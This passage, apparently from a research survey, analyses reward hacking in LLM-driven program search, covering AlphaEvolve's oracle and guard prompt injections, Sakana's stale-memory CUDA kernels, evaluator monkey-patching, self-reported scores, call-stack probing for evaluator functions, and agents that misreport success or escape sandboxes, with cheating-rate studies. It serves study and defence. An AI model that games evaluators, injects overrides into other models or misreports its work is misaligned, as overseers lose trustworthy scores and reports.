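A search loop can also fail to check the information a candidate program receives. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that guess a hidden mathematical function. For a small penalty, a program could put a simple question to an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and was told never to reveal it. The programs eventually phrased their questions in a way that sometimes led the oracle to state the formula while discussing whether the function was periodic. The best programs then differed mainly in how quickly they got the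 oracle to reveal the formula. The researchers restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This worked better, but the oracle often gave wrong answers, so the programs still weren't as reliable as the researchers had hoped.

### An area smaller than the smallest possible one

Evaluators often approximate a quantity because the exact value would take too long to compute or because nobody knows how to compute it. One failure reported by Georgiev and colleagues shows how a search can exploit the difference between the approximation and the exact value, even when everything it returns is genuine.

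The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. Let ρ be the fraction of all possible edges that a large graph contains, and let C(ρ) be the smallest fraction of all possible triangles that such a graph can contain. If the points are split into two equal groups and edges join every pair of points from different groups, then ρ = 1/2 and there are no triangles, so C(1/2) = 0. Three equal groups joined the same way give ρ = 2/3 and the minimum triangle fraction for that ρ, so C(2/3) = 2/9. Mathematicians already knew the whole curve, and the experiment tested whether AlphaEvolve could find it.

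Each candidate returned 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, with its edge fraction on one axis and its triangle fraction on the other. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better, because the aim was to trace the lowest possible curve. AlphaEvolve soon found a candidate whose area was smaller than the area under the true curve.

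The straight lines were the mistake. Between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3, the true minimum is

C(ρ) = (2 − 2s)(2 + s)²/36, where s = √(4 − 6ρ).

Halfway between them, at ρ = 7/12, this gives 0.119, while the straight line from (1/2, 0) to (2/3, 2/9) passes through 0.111. No graph exists at that point on the line. Over the interval, the area under the line is 1/54 and the area under the true curve is 1.05/54, so a candidate with graphs only at the two ends beat the true optimum by about 5%. Adding an optimal graph in the middle would have made its score worse. The true curve also bulges above the straight line between 2/3 and 3/4 and in each later interval, so a candidate could gain in those intervals too.

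The corrected evaluator draws two lines from each point, using facts that hold for every graph:

- **A horizontal line to the left.** Removing edges can't create triangles, so the minimum can't be higher at a smaller ρ.
- **A line with slope 3 to the right.** In a graph with n points, each new edge completes fewer than n triangles. Raising ρ by δ adds about δn²/2 edges and therefore at most δn³/2 triangles. There are about n³/6 possible triangles, so the triangle fraction rises by at most 3δ.

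The score is now the area that lies under all of these lines, which can never be smaller than the true area. The approximation is still crude, but its error can only make a candidate look worse than it is. The same two end graphs give 7/243 over the interval, about 48% more than the true area, and good graphs in between lower the score. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

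To make the task harder, the researchers had asked the model only for 100 lists of numbers and had not told it what problem it was solving. The model therefore had little way to detect that producing the high-scoring lists was cheating, and even a perfectly aligned model would have had no reason to avoid them.

Georgiev and colleagues had found the same weakness in the first problem of their project, where they let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, it eventually found a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the estimate was inaccurate. They would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, for which the integrals reduce to finite sums.

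In another problem, the goal was to arrange infinitely long cylinders so that each touches all the others. The search could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders that meet extremely far away, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a box with sides of length 100.

A more accurate evaluator can slow a search considerably, because the search runs it thousands of times. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast but exploitable evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa around a corner, they report a rigorous volume of 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84.

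The error in the triangle problem was caught quickly because the score beat a proven optimum. An open problem has no proven optimum to compare against, so an impossible score that only slightly beats the true optimum may look like a new record.

### Many tests of the same kind

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. On an n × n grid, an easy construction uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up.

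Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every size n, but they scored it only on perfect squares. It found the optimum for all of them. For other sizes, the program they show found the optimum only sometimes, because the best construction for perfect squares isn't quite the best one in general. Some successful programs also reached the right answer without identifying the principle behind it.

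More tests would not have helped if they had all been perfect squares. The visible tests in SpecBench also missed many faults because most checked one feature at a time. Li and colleagues, however, scored every candidate on a single simulated universe and found no evidence of overfitting when they tried the resulting algorithms on independent ones. That simulation followed about 134 million particles, which form structures in many arrangements, and the best algorithms had only around ten adjustable parameters with which to fit that universe's chance details. Tests seem to be useful to the extent that they cover the relevant differences, and a single varied test can cover more of them than a hundred similar ones.

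For some questions, no feasible set of tests is enough. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, the goal is to find a set of N numbers modulo a prime p with few distinct pairwise sums and few distinct pairwise products. In the best known constructions, the larger of these two counts grows like N^(3/2). AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better with p around a billion and N about the square root of p.

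After analysing the construction, the researchers concluded that the improvement was an artefact of small sizes and would not last as N grew. The relevant effect depends on log log N, which is about 2.3 in these tests and would double only if N exceeded 10⁴⁶. The evaluator counted the sums and products correctly for every set, but it would have been a mistake to treat the result as evidence about how those counts grow.

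### Discovery or exploit

People run these searches hoping to be surprised, so a surprising result could be a discovery or an exploit. Its strangeness doesn't show which it is. The functions that exploited errors in the numerical integration were highly irregular, but a rule against irregular functions would also have rejected a real advance, the step function with 50,000 parts that AlphaEvolve found for a related problem. That function raised a lower bound from 0.9016, the best that other researchers had reached, to 0.961, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues have since reached 0.96275.

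Sometimes the evaluator is right and the users' expectations are wrong. Another problem concerns polynomials whose roots sum to zero. In one special case, the goal is to find how large the sum of the fourth powers of the absolute values of the critical points (the roots of the derivative) can be, relative to the same sum for the roots. Georgiev and colleagues believed that this ratio could reach (n − 2)/n for degree n, which is 0.6 for degree 5. AlphaEvolve's best examples fell short of this whenever n was odd.

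We can check its answer for degree 5 by hand. The polynomial (z − 2)³(z + 3)² has roots 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, which sum to zero, and their fourth powers sum to 210. Its critical points are 2, 2, −3 and −1, and their fourth powers sum to 114. The ratio is 114/210, or about 0.543.

When the researchers examined the search's polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a reason it couldn't reach 0.6. Reaching that ratio would take real roots that all have the same absolute value, and an odd number of these can't sum to zero unless they are all zero. The researchers conjectured that AlphaEvolve's value was the true maximum, and another mathematician later proved it.

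In this problem and the triangle problem, the result contradicted what the researchers expected, and mathematics could settle which was right. In other cases, such as the tiling program, the answer depends on what the user wants. The Olympiad asked only about a grid of size 2025, which is 45², so a program that is optimal on perfect squares fully solves the construction part of the original question. It fails only for someone who wants a method for every size.

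A reasonable test is whether the users would still want the program if they understood exactly how it gets its score. Georgiev and colleagues describe an experiment in which even this test has no single answer. They invented a logic puzzle in which three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One of three guards always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that asked the questions in English, with cheap language models playing the guards. Each program's score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

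Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy. It asks each guard what the guard would say if asked about a door. A liar has to lie about its own lie, so the answer comes out true. On paper this wins $110 every time, but the cheap models could not reliably follow such convoluted questions. The search then tried other wordings:

| What the program did | Average prize |
|---|---|
| Open a door at random | $70 |
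| Perfect strategy, first wording | $83 |
| The same kind of question, reworded | $93 to $94 |
| Ask for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| Ask the guard to answer as the truth-teller would | $98 |
| Claim that a system error requires a truthful answer | $103 |
| Announce an override that suspends the guard's personality | $110 |

The last program contains almost no logic. If the user wanted to see the puzzle solved, the $83 program is perfect and the $110 program is an exploit, but if the user wanted as much money as possible from these particular guards, the $110 program is the best one. The programs in the middle of the table are harder to classify. Rewording a question so that a weak model can follow it seems fair whichever the user wanted, and each later wording goes only a little further than the one before.

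Whether a model cheats deliberately does not determine whether its program serves the user. In its notes during the run, AlphaEvolve proposed "prompt injection", slipping new instructions into a model's input, and described this as an attack on the simulation. The cheating was deliberate, but the result may still have been what the user wanted. In the triangle problem, the cheating was unintentional and the result was worthless.

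The puzzle's text doesn't settle which reading is right. The player's stated goal of maximising expected profit favours the override, but the rules for how each guard answers favour the logical strategy. A model whose only goal was to do what its user meant would have needed clarification, and the loop gave it no way to get any.

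## Programs that interfere with their own scoring

In the three-door puzzle, an override message changed what the guards said, but the evaluator still counted the prize money correctly. Other candidates raise their scores by affecting the measurement itself. For example, the GenProg program that deleted the answer files got full marks because the scoring code had nothing left to compare its output with. Language models write programs that affect their scoring in more elaborate ways, sometimes apparently on purpose and sometimes perhaps through a bug.

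### How a candidate reaches the evaluator

AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but a candidate program may still be able to change how that function behaves. The evaluator has to run a candidate to score it, and the simplest way is to load the candidate into the evaluator's own process (a running program with its own memory). Python code can inspect and change almost everything else in its process, including functions that the evaluator is about to call. These changes affect only the copy in memory, so the evaluator's file stays as the user wrote it.

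The candidate and the evaluator may also share the memory of a graphics processor, in which case one can read data that the other left behind. If the score is a running time, the way the candidate organises its work can affect what the clock measures. The candidate also has to return its result as printed text, a file or an object in memory, and it may be able to include other data along with it.

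### A list that misreports its length

The redefined list that an AlphaEvolve user described to Bäuerle and colleagues shows how little access a candidate needs.

Python finds the length of an object by running code that belongs to the object. For an ordinary list, this code returns the number of items. But a candidate can define its own type of list, and the evaluator then runs the candidate's code to get the length. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible without putting any two too close together. The evaluator goes through the points, checks every distance and takes the length of the list as the score. A list that contains ten well-spaced points but returns a length of 1,000 passes every check and scores 1,000.

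This evaluator gives the right score for every ordinary list, so a mathematician reading it would probably find nothing wrong. Bäuerle and colleagues mention that candidates can, by returning unexpected types, get high scores without working any better.

Such code is probably deliberate, but it could also be written without any intent to cheat. A program might sensibly save space by storing only one point from each symmetric pair and defining the length to include the mirror images. The score would then be false, because the evaluator would count all the points but check the distances between only half of them.

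### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of this kind is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Machine-learning researchers usually build models from ready-made operations in a software library called PyTorch. Specialists can sometimes speed up an operation by writing a custom kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors, but few people know how.

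*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an outer loop that automates this work. A language model first translates a PyTorch operation into a working kernel. An evolutionary search then tries to speed it up, taking four proposals per round from a group of models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. The evaluator checks each kernel's output against PyTorch's, and the proxy score is the kernel's speedup over PyTorch.

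On 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, the system produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own version. The median speedup on those 186 tasks was 1.52 times, though the paper reported speedups of 50 times or more on a few operations. The publicity stressed the larger speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations.

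People outside the company then tested the kernels. One that had supposedly run 150 times faster than PyTorch turned out to be about three times slower. The paper credits a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to discover that the system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which announces a revised version of the benchmark, describes an exploit of this type. To check a kernel, the evaluator also runs the PyTorch operation, which writes the correct answer into the graphics processor's memory. When the program no longer needs that block of memory, PyTorch can reuse it the next time a block of the same size is needed, without erasing the contents first, to save time. If a kernel receives this block for its output and does nothing, the evaluator reads the old contents and finds the correct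 answer, and the kernel appears to be extremely fast.

Testing such a kernel on more inputs doesn't expose the problem, because PyTorch computes the correct answer for each new input and leaves it in memory. Lange and colleagues say they checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, which is normally good practice, but a kernel that reads PyTorch's answers from memory would pass every time.

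### The correction and what remained of the gains

Sakana apologised within days. According to the paper, the exploit avoided the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a statement that Halfacree added to the article on 24 February, the company changed this to "a number of cases" and said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Halfacree's original text had already mentioned that the company threw out early results because they reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, but other bad results evidently remained.

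Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia article, quotes Ha as saying that preliminary results put the improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, a range that includes the paper's median of 1.52. A few false results can greatly inflate the maximum speedup while barely changing the median, so the typical result may have been roughly right.

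*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports results from a revised version of the system with newer models. The average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

This drop does not measure the effect of interference with the evaluator. The researchers excluded 88 tasks, and for 74 of them one reason was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had judged the PyTorch code inefficient or redundant. Other tasks had outputs that were very close to zero or hardly depended on the input, so a kernel could pass without doing the intended computation.

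Both examples of cheating printed in the follow-up paper are of this sort. In one, the task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch code didn't use this structure. The kernel did, multiplying each row by one number, and ran 51 times faster, which is ordinary good programming. In the other, a long calculation ends by applying softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a set of numbers into fractions that add up to 1, so the answer for a single number is always 1. The kernel returned that constant and ran 124 times faster. Its output is right for every input, but the operation is useless, so nobody benefits from a faster version.

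The February paper's examples of 50-fold speedups were diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions, and the softmax task also contains a 3D convolution. Some of the most extreme claimed speedups may therefore have been accurate measurements on badly chosen tasks, with no memory exploit.

Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several starting states and input sizes and measures their speed in more than one way. On this benchmark, the search sped up the forward pass, the calculation a model performs when people use it, by up to 2.5 times. The gains were smaller for the backward pass, which training also needs. When the researchers tried some kernels on input sizes the search had not used, those for two simple operations became slower relative to PyTorch, while one for a more complex neural-network block kept its advantage. The system did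 produce useful kernels, but the gains were far below 100-fold.

The original archive remains awkward to use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (March 2026) describes a review of Sakana's kernels, intended to allow a comparison with the researchers' own on 59 tasks. The review starts with the fastest kernel marked as correct. If a detector classifies that kernel as gaming, or as merely calling PyTorch, the review rejects it and moves on to the next fastest. It may reject every kernel on the list.

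### Recurring patterns in KernelBench

Stale memory is one of four patterns of reward hacking that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab says are common on KernelBench. Another distorts the timing. A program can send work to a graphics processor and continue without waiting for it to finish, and the processor can keep several queues of work, called streams. If the kernel computes on one stream while the evaluator times another, the recorded time can be far too short. A model could write such a kernel in good faith, since good programmers use extra streams to let tasks overlap, but the evaluator would still overstate its speed.

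The remaining two patterns don't tamper with the measurement, but they avoid writing a kernel that does the work. Some candidates contain no CUDA code and call existing library operations instead. Others contain a CUDA kernel but never run it, and get their answer from a library or a simpler method. The unused kernel seems meant to give the appearance of following the instructions, although it might also be left over from an abandoned attempt. These candidates gain little in a loop that selects for speed unless the library call is faster than the baseline. They matter more when the loop rewards any correct answer.

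The lab reports that new exploits appear even after it patches the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. It suggests comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit, and there is a problem with any result that shows a kernel finishing in less than 0.138 milliseconds.

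This check would catch many kernels that do nothing, but it would miss any false speedup that stays within the limit. It could also wrongly flag the softmax kernel, which can skip the long calculation and still be correct, so it might beat a limit based on that calculation.

KernelBench v0.1 also made many tasks larger, because some had run so briefly that starting the kernel took up most of the measured time. One simple operation went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. If starting a kernel takes 0.005 milliseconds, a kernel that does nothing would have appeared 2.6 times faster than the old task and would appear about 1,400 times faster than the new one. A search would favour it in both cases if it had the top score, but a person would be much more likely to notice a speedup of 1,400 times.

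### Programs that look for the evaluator

Some exploits are much harder to explain as accidents. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) compared search methods on several tasks, including the data-transfer task Cloudcast. They read some of the resulting programs and found reward hacking.

A program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to use the evaluator's functions to score different plans, so that it could return the one with the best score. It looked for these functions on the call stack, the computer's record of functions that are waiting for other functions to finish. The evaluator's functions were on the stack because the evaluator had called the program. The program searched for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner".

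The score was 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, or a cost of about $99. Programs that hacked the reward typically scored above 0.015, or a cost of less than $66.

Some of the resulting plans may still have been good, since a plan's cost doesn't depend on how the program found it if the simulator is accurate. But the Cloudcast task asked for an algorithm, and this one works only when it can call an evaluator. Testing plans on the evaluator also gives a program many chances to find errors in the simulator, and the score doesn't show whether it did.

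Sakarvadia and colleagues removed all Cloudcast programs that scored above 0.015. This seems adequate for comparing search methods, which was their purpose. As a general defence the cutoff has gaps, since it would keep a program that consulted the evaluator and scored 0.012, and would remove a legitimate program that scored above 0.015.

An algorithm for planning data transfers doesn't normally need to examine the function that called it. The model must have expected an evaluator and guessed the names of its functions. We can be fairly confident that it meant to use the evaluator, but less confident that it considered this forbidden. Engineers often test plans on a simulator, and the model may have seen this as a clever way to get one.

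Farahbakhsh and colleagues saw something similar in the workload-balancing task where candidates printed their inputs. The agent couldn't read the file of upcoming workloads from its own workspace, but the programs it submitted ran where the file was accessible. Some candidates included code written to read the file, which raised the score from 0.25 to 0.44. A keyword filter did not stop this, because a program can build the file's path from smaller pieces.

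### Candidates that supply their own score

A candidate program that runs in the same process as the evaluator can get a high score without solving the task, because it can change the scoring code. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a candidate for the signal-cleaning task that replaced the evaluator's correlation function with one that always returned a billion. The evaluator called the replacement and gave the candidate a score of 200 million.

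Another candidate printed a line that gave its own score as a billion, then exited. The evaluator read the score from the printed output, so it reported a billion.

Moving the candidate to a separate process does not solve the problem if the evaluator loads the candidate's result unsafely. In the table-ordering task, the candidate returned its table as a pickle, a Python format that stores objects so that another program can rebuild them. A pickle file can include instructions that run during loading, so a candidate could execute code inside the scoring process.

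Farahbakhsh and colleagues say they found these weaknesses while adapting other people's evaluators, and do not say that a search produced the programs. The programs are evidence that the evaluators could be manipulated, but not that language models often manipulate them in these ways.

The absurd scores also make the problem look easier to detect than it is. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a simple range check would reject a value of a billion. But the check would accept a replacement function that always returned 0.98, and the final score might then look like a modest improvement.

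A model would hardly replace a correlation function with a constant by accident, but it might, without meaning to cheat, write a program that prints an estimate of its own score. The program might print this to show its progress, in the format that the evaluator happens to use. If the estimate is too high and the evaluator reads that line, the program gets a higher score than it should.

### How a bug can become the winner

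Stale memory is the exploit that most plausibly began as a bug. Programmers routinely request memory for a kernel's output without clearing it, because the kernel is supposed to overwrite all of it. Both kernels that Lange and colleagues print in the follow-up do this. If a bug makes such a kernel stop early or write its results to the wrong place, the old contents remain.

Bugs were common. Of the 30,615 kernels in the archive that Sakana released with the February paper, 4,084 failed because their output was inaccurate. A kernel that writes nothing usually leaves meaningless numbers in its output memory, and the evaluator rejects it. It passes only if that memory happens to hold the correct answer already.

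Even if this is rare, a search can find it. The archive has an average of about 122 kernels for each of the 250 tasks. Suppose one kernel in a thousand does nothing and receives the right block of memory. If these accidents are independent and every task has 122 kernels, between 11% and 12% of the tasks will have at least one such kernel. It will probably win on those tasks, because kernels that do the work are slower.

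Reducing bugs would make such accidents less common. In their follow-up, Lange and colleagues had language models check each kernel for errors before running it, which raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. But the checks were right only 73–82% of the time, depending on the type of error, and one missed faulty kernel is enough to cause the same problem in a search.

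None of this proves that the AI CUDA Engineer's exploit began as an accident. A model could also have deliberately written a kernel to use the correct answer that was still in memory, and the finished code might look much the same.

Whatever its origin, the empty kernel then appears in later prompts as the fastest example. If a well-behaved model notices that this kernel never writes its output and repairs it, the new kernel has to do the computation, so it takes longer and scores lower than its parent. If the model only tidied the code and left the bug in place, the new kernel would tie for first.

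## Which of the model's constraints survive the search

A model that repairs the empty kernel behaves well, but the repair doesn't change what the search returns. Some constraints are more durable. AlphaEvolve, for example, edits only the code that the user has marked as open to change, however many rounds the search runs.

A constraint survives the search if breaking it doesn't raise the score, or if something the search can't change enforces it at every step. A constraint that exists only as a tendency of the proposer erodes when breaking it raises the score.

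### Why the payoff matters more than the starting rate

Take a large population of programs in which a fraction *p* break some constraint, and suppose that their children break it too. Breaking it adds δ to a program's score and makes no other difference. If the loop picks parents with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), the weighting that soft best-of-n uses, then after t rounds the odds that a program breaks the constraint are

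*p*/(1 − *p*) × e^(λδt).

If the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, a breach found in 1% of programs reaches 37% after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. If δ is zero, the share stays at 1%, and if δ is negative, it shrinks. Better training lowers *p*, but cutting it from 1% to 0.1% delays the growth by only about six rounds. Lowering *p* helps much more in a small search, which may end before the model ever writes the breach.

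Enforcing a constraint prevents selection from choosing a candidate that breaches it, however large the payoff. But enforcement has to work on every candidate, because a filter that misses one breach in a thousand only lowers *p*.

A constraint can disappear over a long lineage even if keeping it doesn't lower the score. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of deleting a check for unusual inputs, no test covers the check, and the model never restores it. After 100 edits, there is a 63% chance that the check is gone, even though selection never favoured removing it. In a long search, such a constraint therefore survives only if the model is much more likely to restore it when it is missing than to delete it when it is present.

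### Six constraints

The table applies the test to six properties that people might hope a loop inherits from its model. "Direct" means someone has observed the outcome in a search or feedback loop around a model with fixed weights. "Inference" means only the reasoning above supports the outcome.

| Constraint | What holds it in place | Does breaking it raise the score? | Expected result | Evidence |
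|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Training | Yes, if harmful content is what scores | Erodes, where it applies at all | Direct that loops rarely trigger refusals; inference that selection erodes them |
| Sandbox permissions | Software outside the candidate | Often | Survives as far as the software really blocks the action | Direct for leaks |
| Readable code | Habit | Usually not, except when speed is the score | Mostly survives, with some drift | Inference |
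| Honest description of the program | Training | Only if someone's reading of it affects selection | Survives until a reviewer's verdict counts | Inference |
| Effort to do the task as meant | Training | Yes, if the evaluator has a flaw within reach | Erodes | Direct |
| Unscored qualities, such as robustness and safety margins | Habit | Often, because they cost something that the score counts | Erodes where there is a trade-off | Direct for several qualities; inference for safety margins |

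Refusals depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules, covering matters such as airline tickets and drug patents. When they asked a model outright for loopholes, it often refused. When they asked it for a high score under the same rules and sampled many answers, it almost never refused, and its strategies still exploited loopholes. Even if a model recognised a harmful request and refused it 99% of the time, 100 samples would have a 63% chance of containing at least one compliant answer. The search would select that answer because a refusal earns no points.

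A rule that exists only in the instructions is a tendency of the model, even if people call it a permission. A sandbox is different, but only if it works. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' load-balancing task, the agent couldn't open the file of upcoming workloads, but its programs could, and some of them did. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

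A search loop that selects programs without using their descriptions doesn't directly favour dishonest descriptions. The rate of dishonesty should therefore stay roughly the same as the model's ordinary rate, which isn't zero. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the whole set.

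The incentive changes once a reviewer can reject candidates for what they appear to do. Liu and colleagues wrote a rule against each successful loophole and carried on for 100 rounds. Later strategies often kept the same mechanism but sounded more compliant. Those models' weights were changing, so this isn't direct evidence about frozen models, but a filter based on wording should favour well-worded candidates in either case. Self-review would be a weak safeguard, since the model, when asked to critique the loopholes it had found, flagged only 37% of them. An honest description may not help either, because a model that hasn't noticed its kernel is empty will describe it as fast.

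Search tends to remove safety margins because they nearly always lower the score. Suppose a candidate program searches for good packings and has to finish within 60 seconds. A careful programmer might stop it at 50. A version that runs for 59.9 seconds finds slightly better packings, so the loop keeps it, but it fails on a slower machine. The same kind of trade-off led to MadEvolve's loss of accuracy at large scales and to some of the KernelBench programs that were faster on their own but gave no benefit in a full model.

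### Feedback loops in 2024

By 2024, researchers had seen search loops around frozen models worsen qualities that the score didn't measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes work from the same year by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. Simulated people supplied the reactions, so we can't infer from this result how real readers would have responded. We would expect this pattern if provocative posts attract attention and the score doesn't penalize them.

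Pan and colleagues studied something closer to specification gaming, where the judge's score departs from the quality it is supposed to measure. One copy of a model graded each of 23 college application essays against a rubric and suggested improvements, another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three human graders per essay then applied the same rubric without seeing the earlier drafts.

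With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation improved by both measures, but human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or dropped. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human graders also rated its later essays as better.

This loop always kept the latest essay instead of selecting among drafts, so the feedback alone must have produced the drift. The judge's memory was a large part of the problem, because the same model grading one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. When the writer and the judge saw different amounts of history, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. An evaluator that shares the proposer's context is therefore a poor example of something selection can't vary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now long out of date, though,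 and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether better models would still have this problem.

### A larger test in 2026

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that several recent models still game tests. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade gaming the tests, and they could report the fault. Some worked in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected.

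GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents cheated 94% of the time when they saw an accepted cheat in the file and 4% of the time when they saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Even with an empty file, and so no example to copy, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents in teams that also started with an empty file but weren't told this cheated in 4 of 68.

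Vaid also kept the cheat and changed only the file's description of it. With a line added to say that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% without it. So approval affects whether agents copy a cheat, but they also learn a method from the example. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

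The prompts in an evolutionary loop present earlier high-scoring solutions as good work. When one of those solutions is an exploit, the prompt both provides a working example and endorses it, even for a model that would rarely have found the exploit or would have found it and not used it.

The effect seems to depend on what is in the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An outer loop usually starts a fresh call for every candidate, so the effect would last as long as the exploit stays in the prompts. In an evolved population, that can be a long time.

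One model, Claude Opus 5.5, kept to the rule, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that a model's tendency to follow a rule can be strong enough to resist this pressure. The result may not carry over to other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Results also varied by task. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

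Vaid's agents also weren't selected by score, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The study measures what happens to a model's tendencies when exploits appear in its prompt, not how a search would put them there.

### Search compared with training

Liu and colleagues compared search around a frozen model with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. To build 32 of their rule systems, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes. They counted how many of the removed amendments matched a loophole that the model's strategies exploited. Another 20 systems were realistic institutions with planted loopholes, and 20 more put the same loopholes in fictional worlds.

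Each method had the same number of attempts, with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B writing the strategies. IterPrompt shows the model a growing list of loopholes that it may no longer use, and EvoPrompt evolves a population, with the model doing the mutation and crossover. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found:

| Method | Weights change? | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
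|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| IterPrompt | No | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | No | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

A search can find loopholes even when the model's weights are left alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that search without training can't match reinforcement learning. That holds for the real regulations, and on one social-media task training scored 25 times as high as IterPrompt. On the planted loopholes, though, search with frozen weights did as well as training or better. Training on the real regulations raised results on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points, but that figure is for the best of several checkpoints, which is itself a form of best-of-n.

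It is less clear that the search made rare behaviour common. The first strategy that best-of-n recorded for each real regulation matched 34% of the known loopholes on average, so the model probably wrote such strategies fairly often. Whether these strategies were misbehaviour also depends on whose intentions count. In the airline task, the model advised a traveller to book a cheaper flight that stops at the real destination and skip the last leg. The airline's rules forbid this, but the traveller asked for the lowest fare and might welcome the advice.

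### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, compared 20 models in its December 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol was at 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

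*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rest of Gray Swan's range. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, four open-weight models were between 16.6% and 44.1%, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. The uncertainty is large, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

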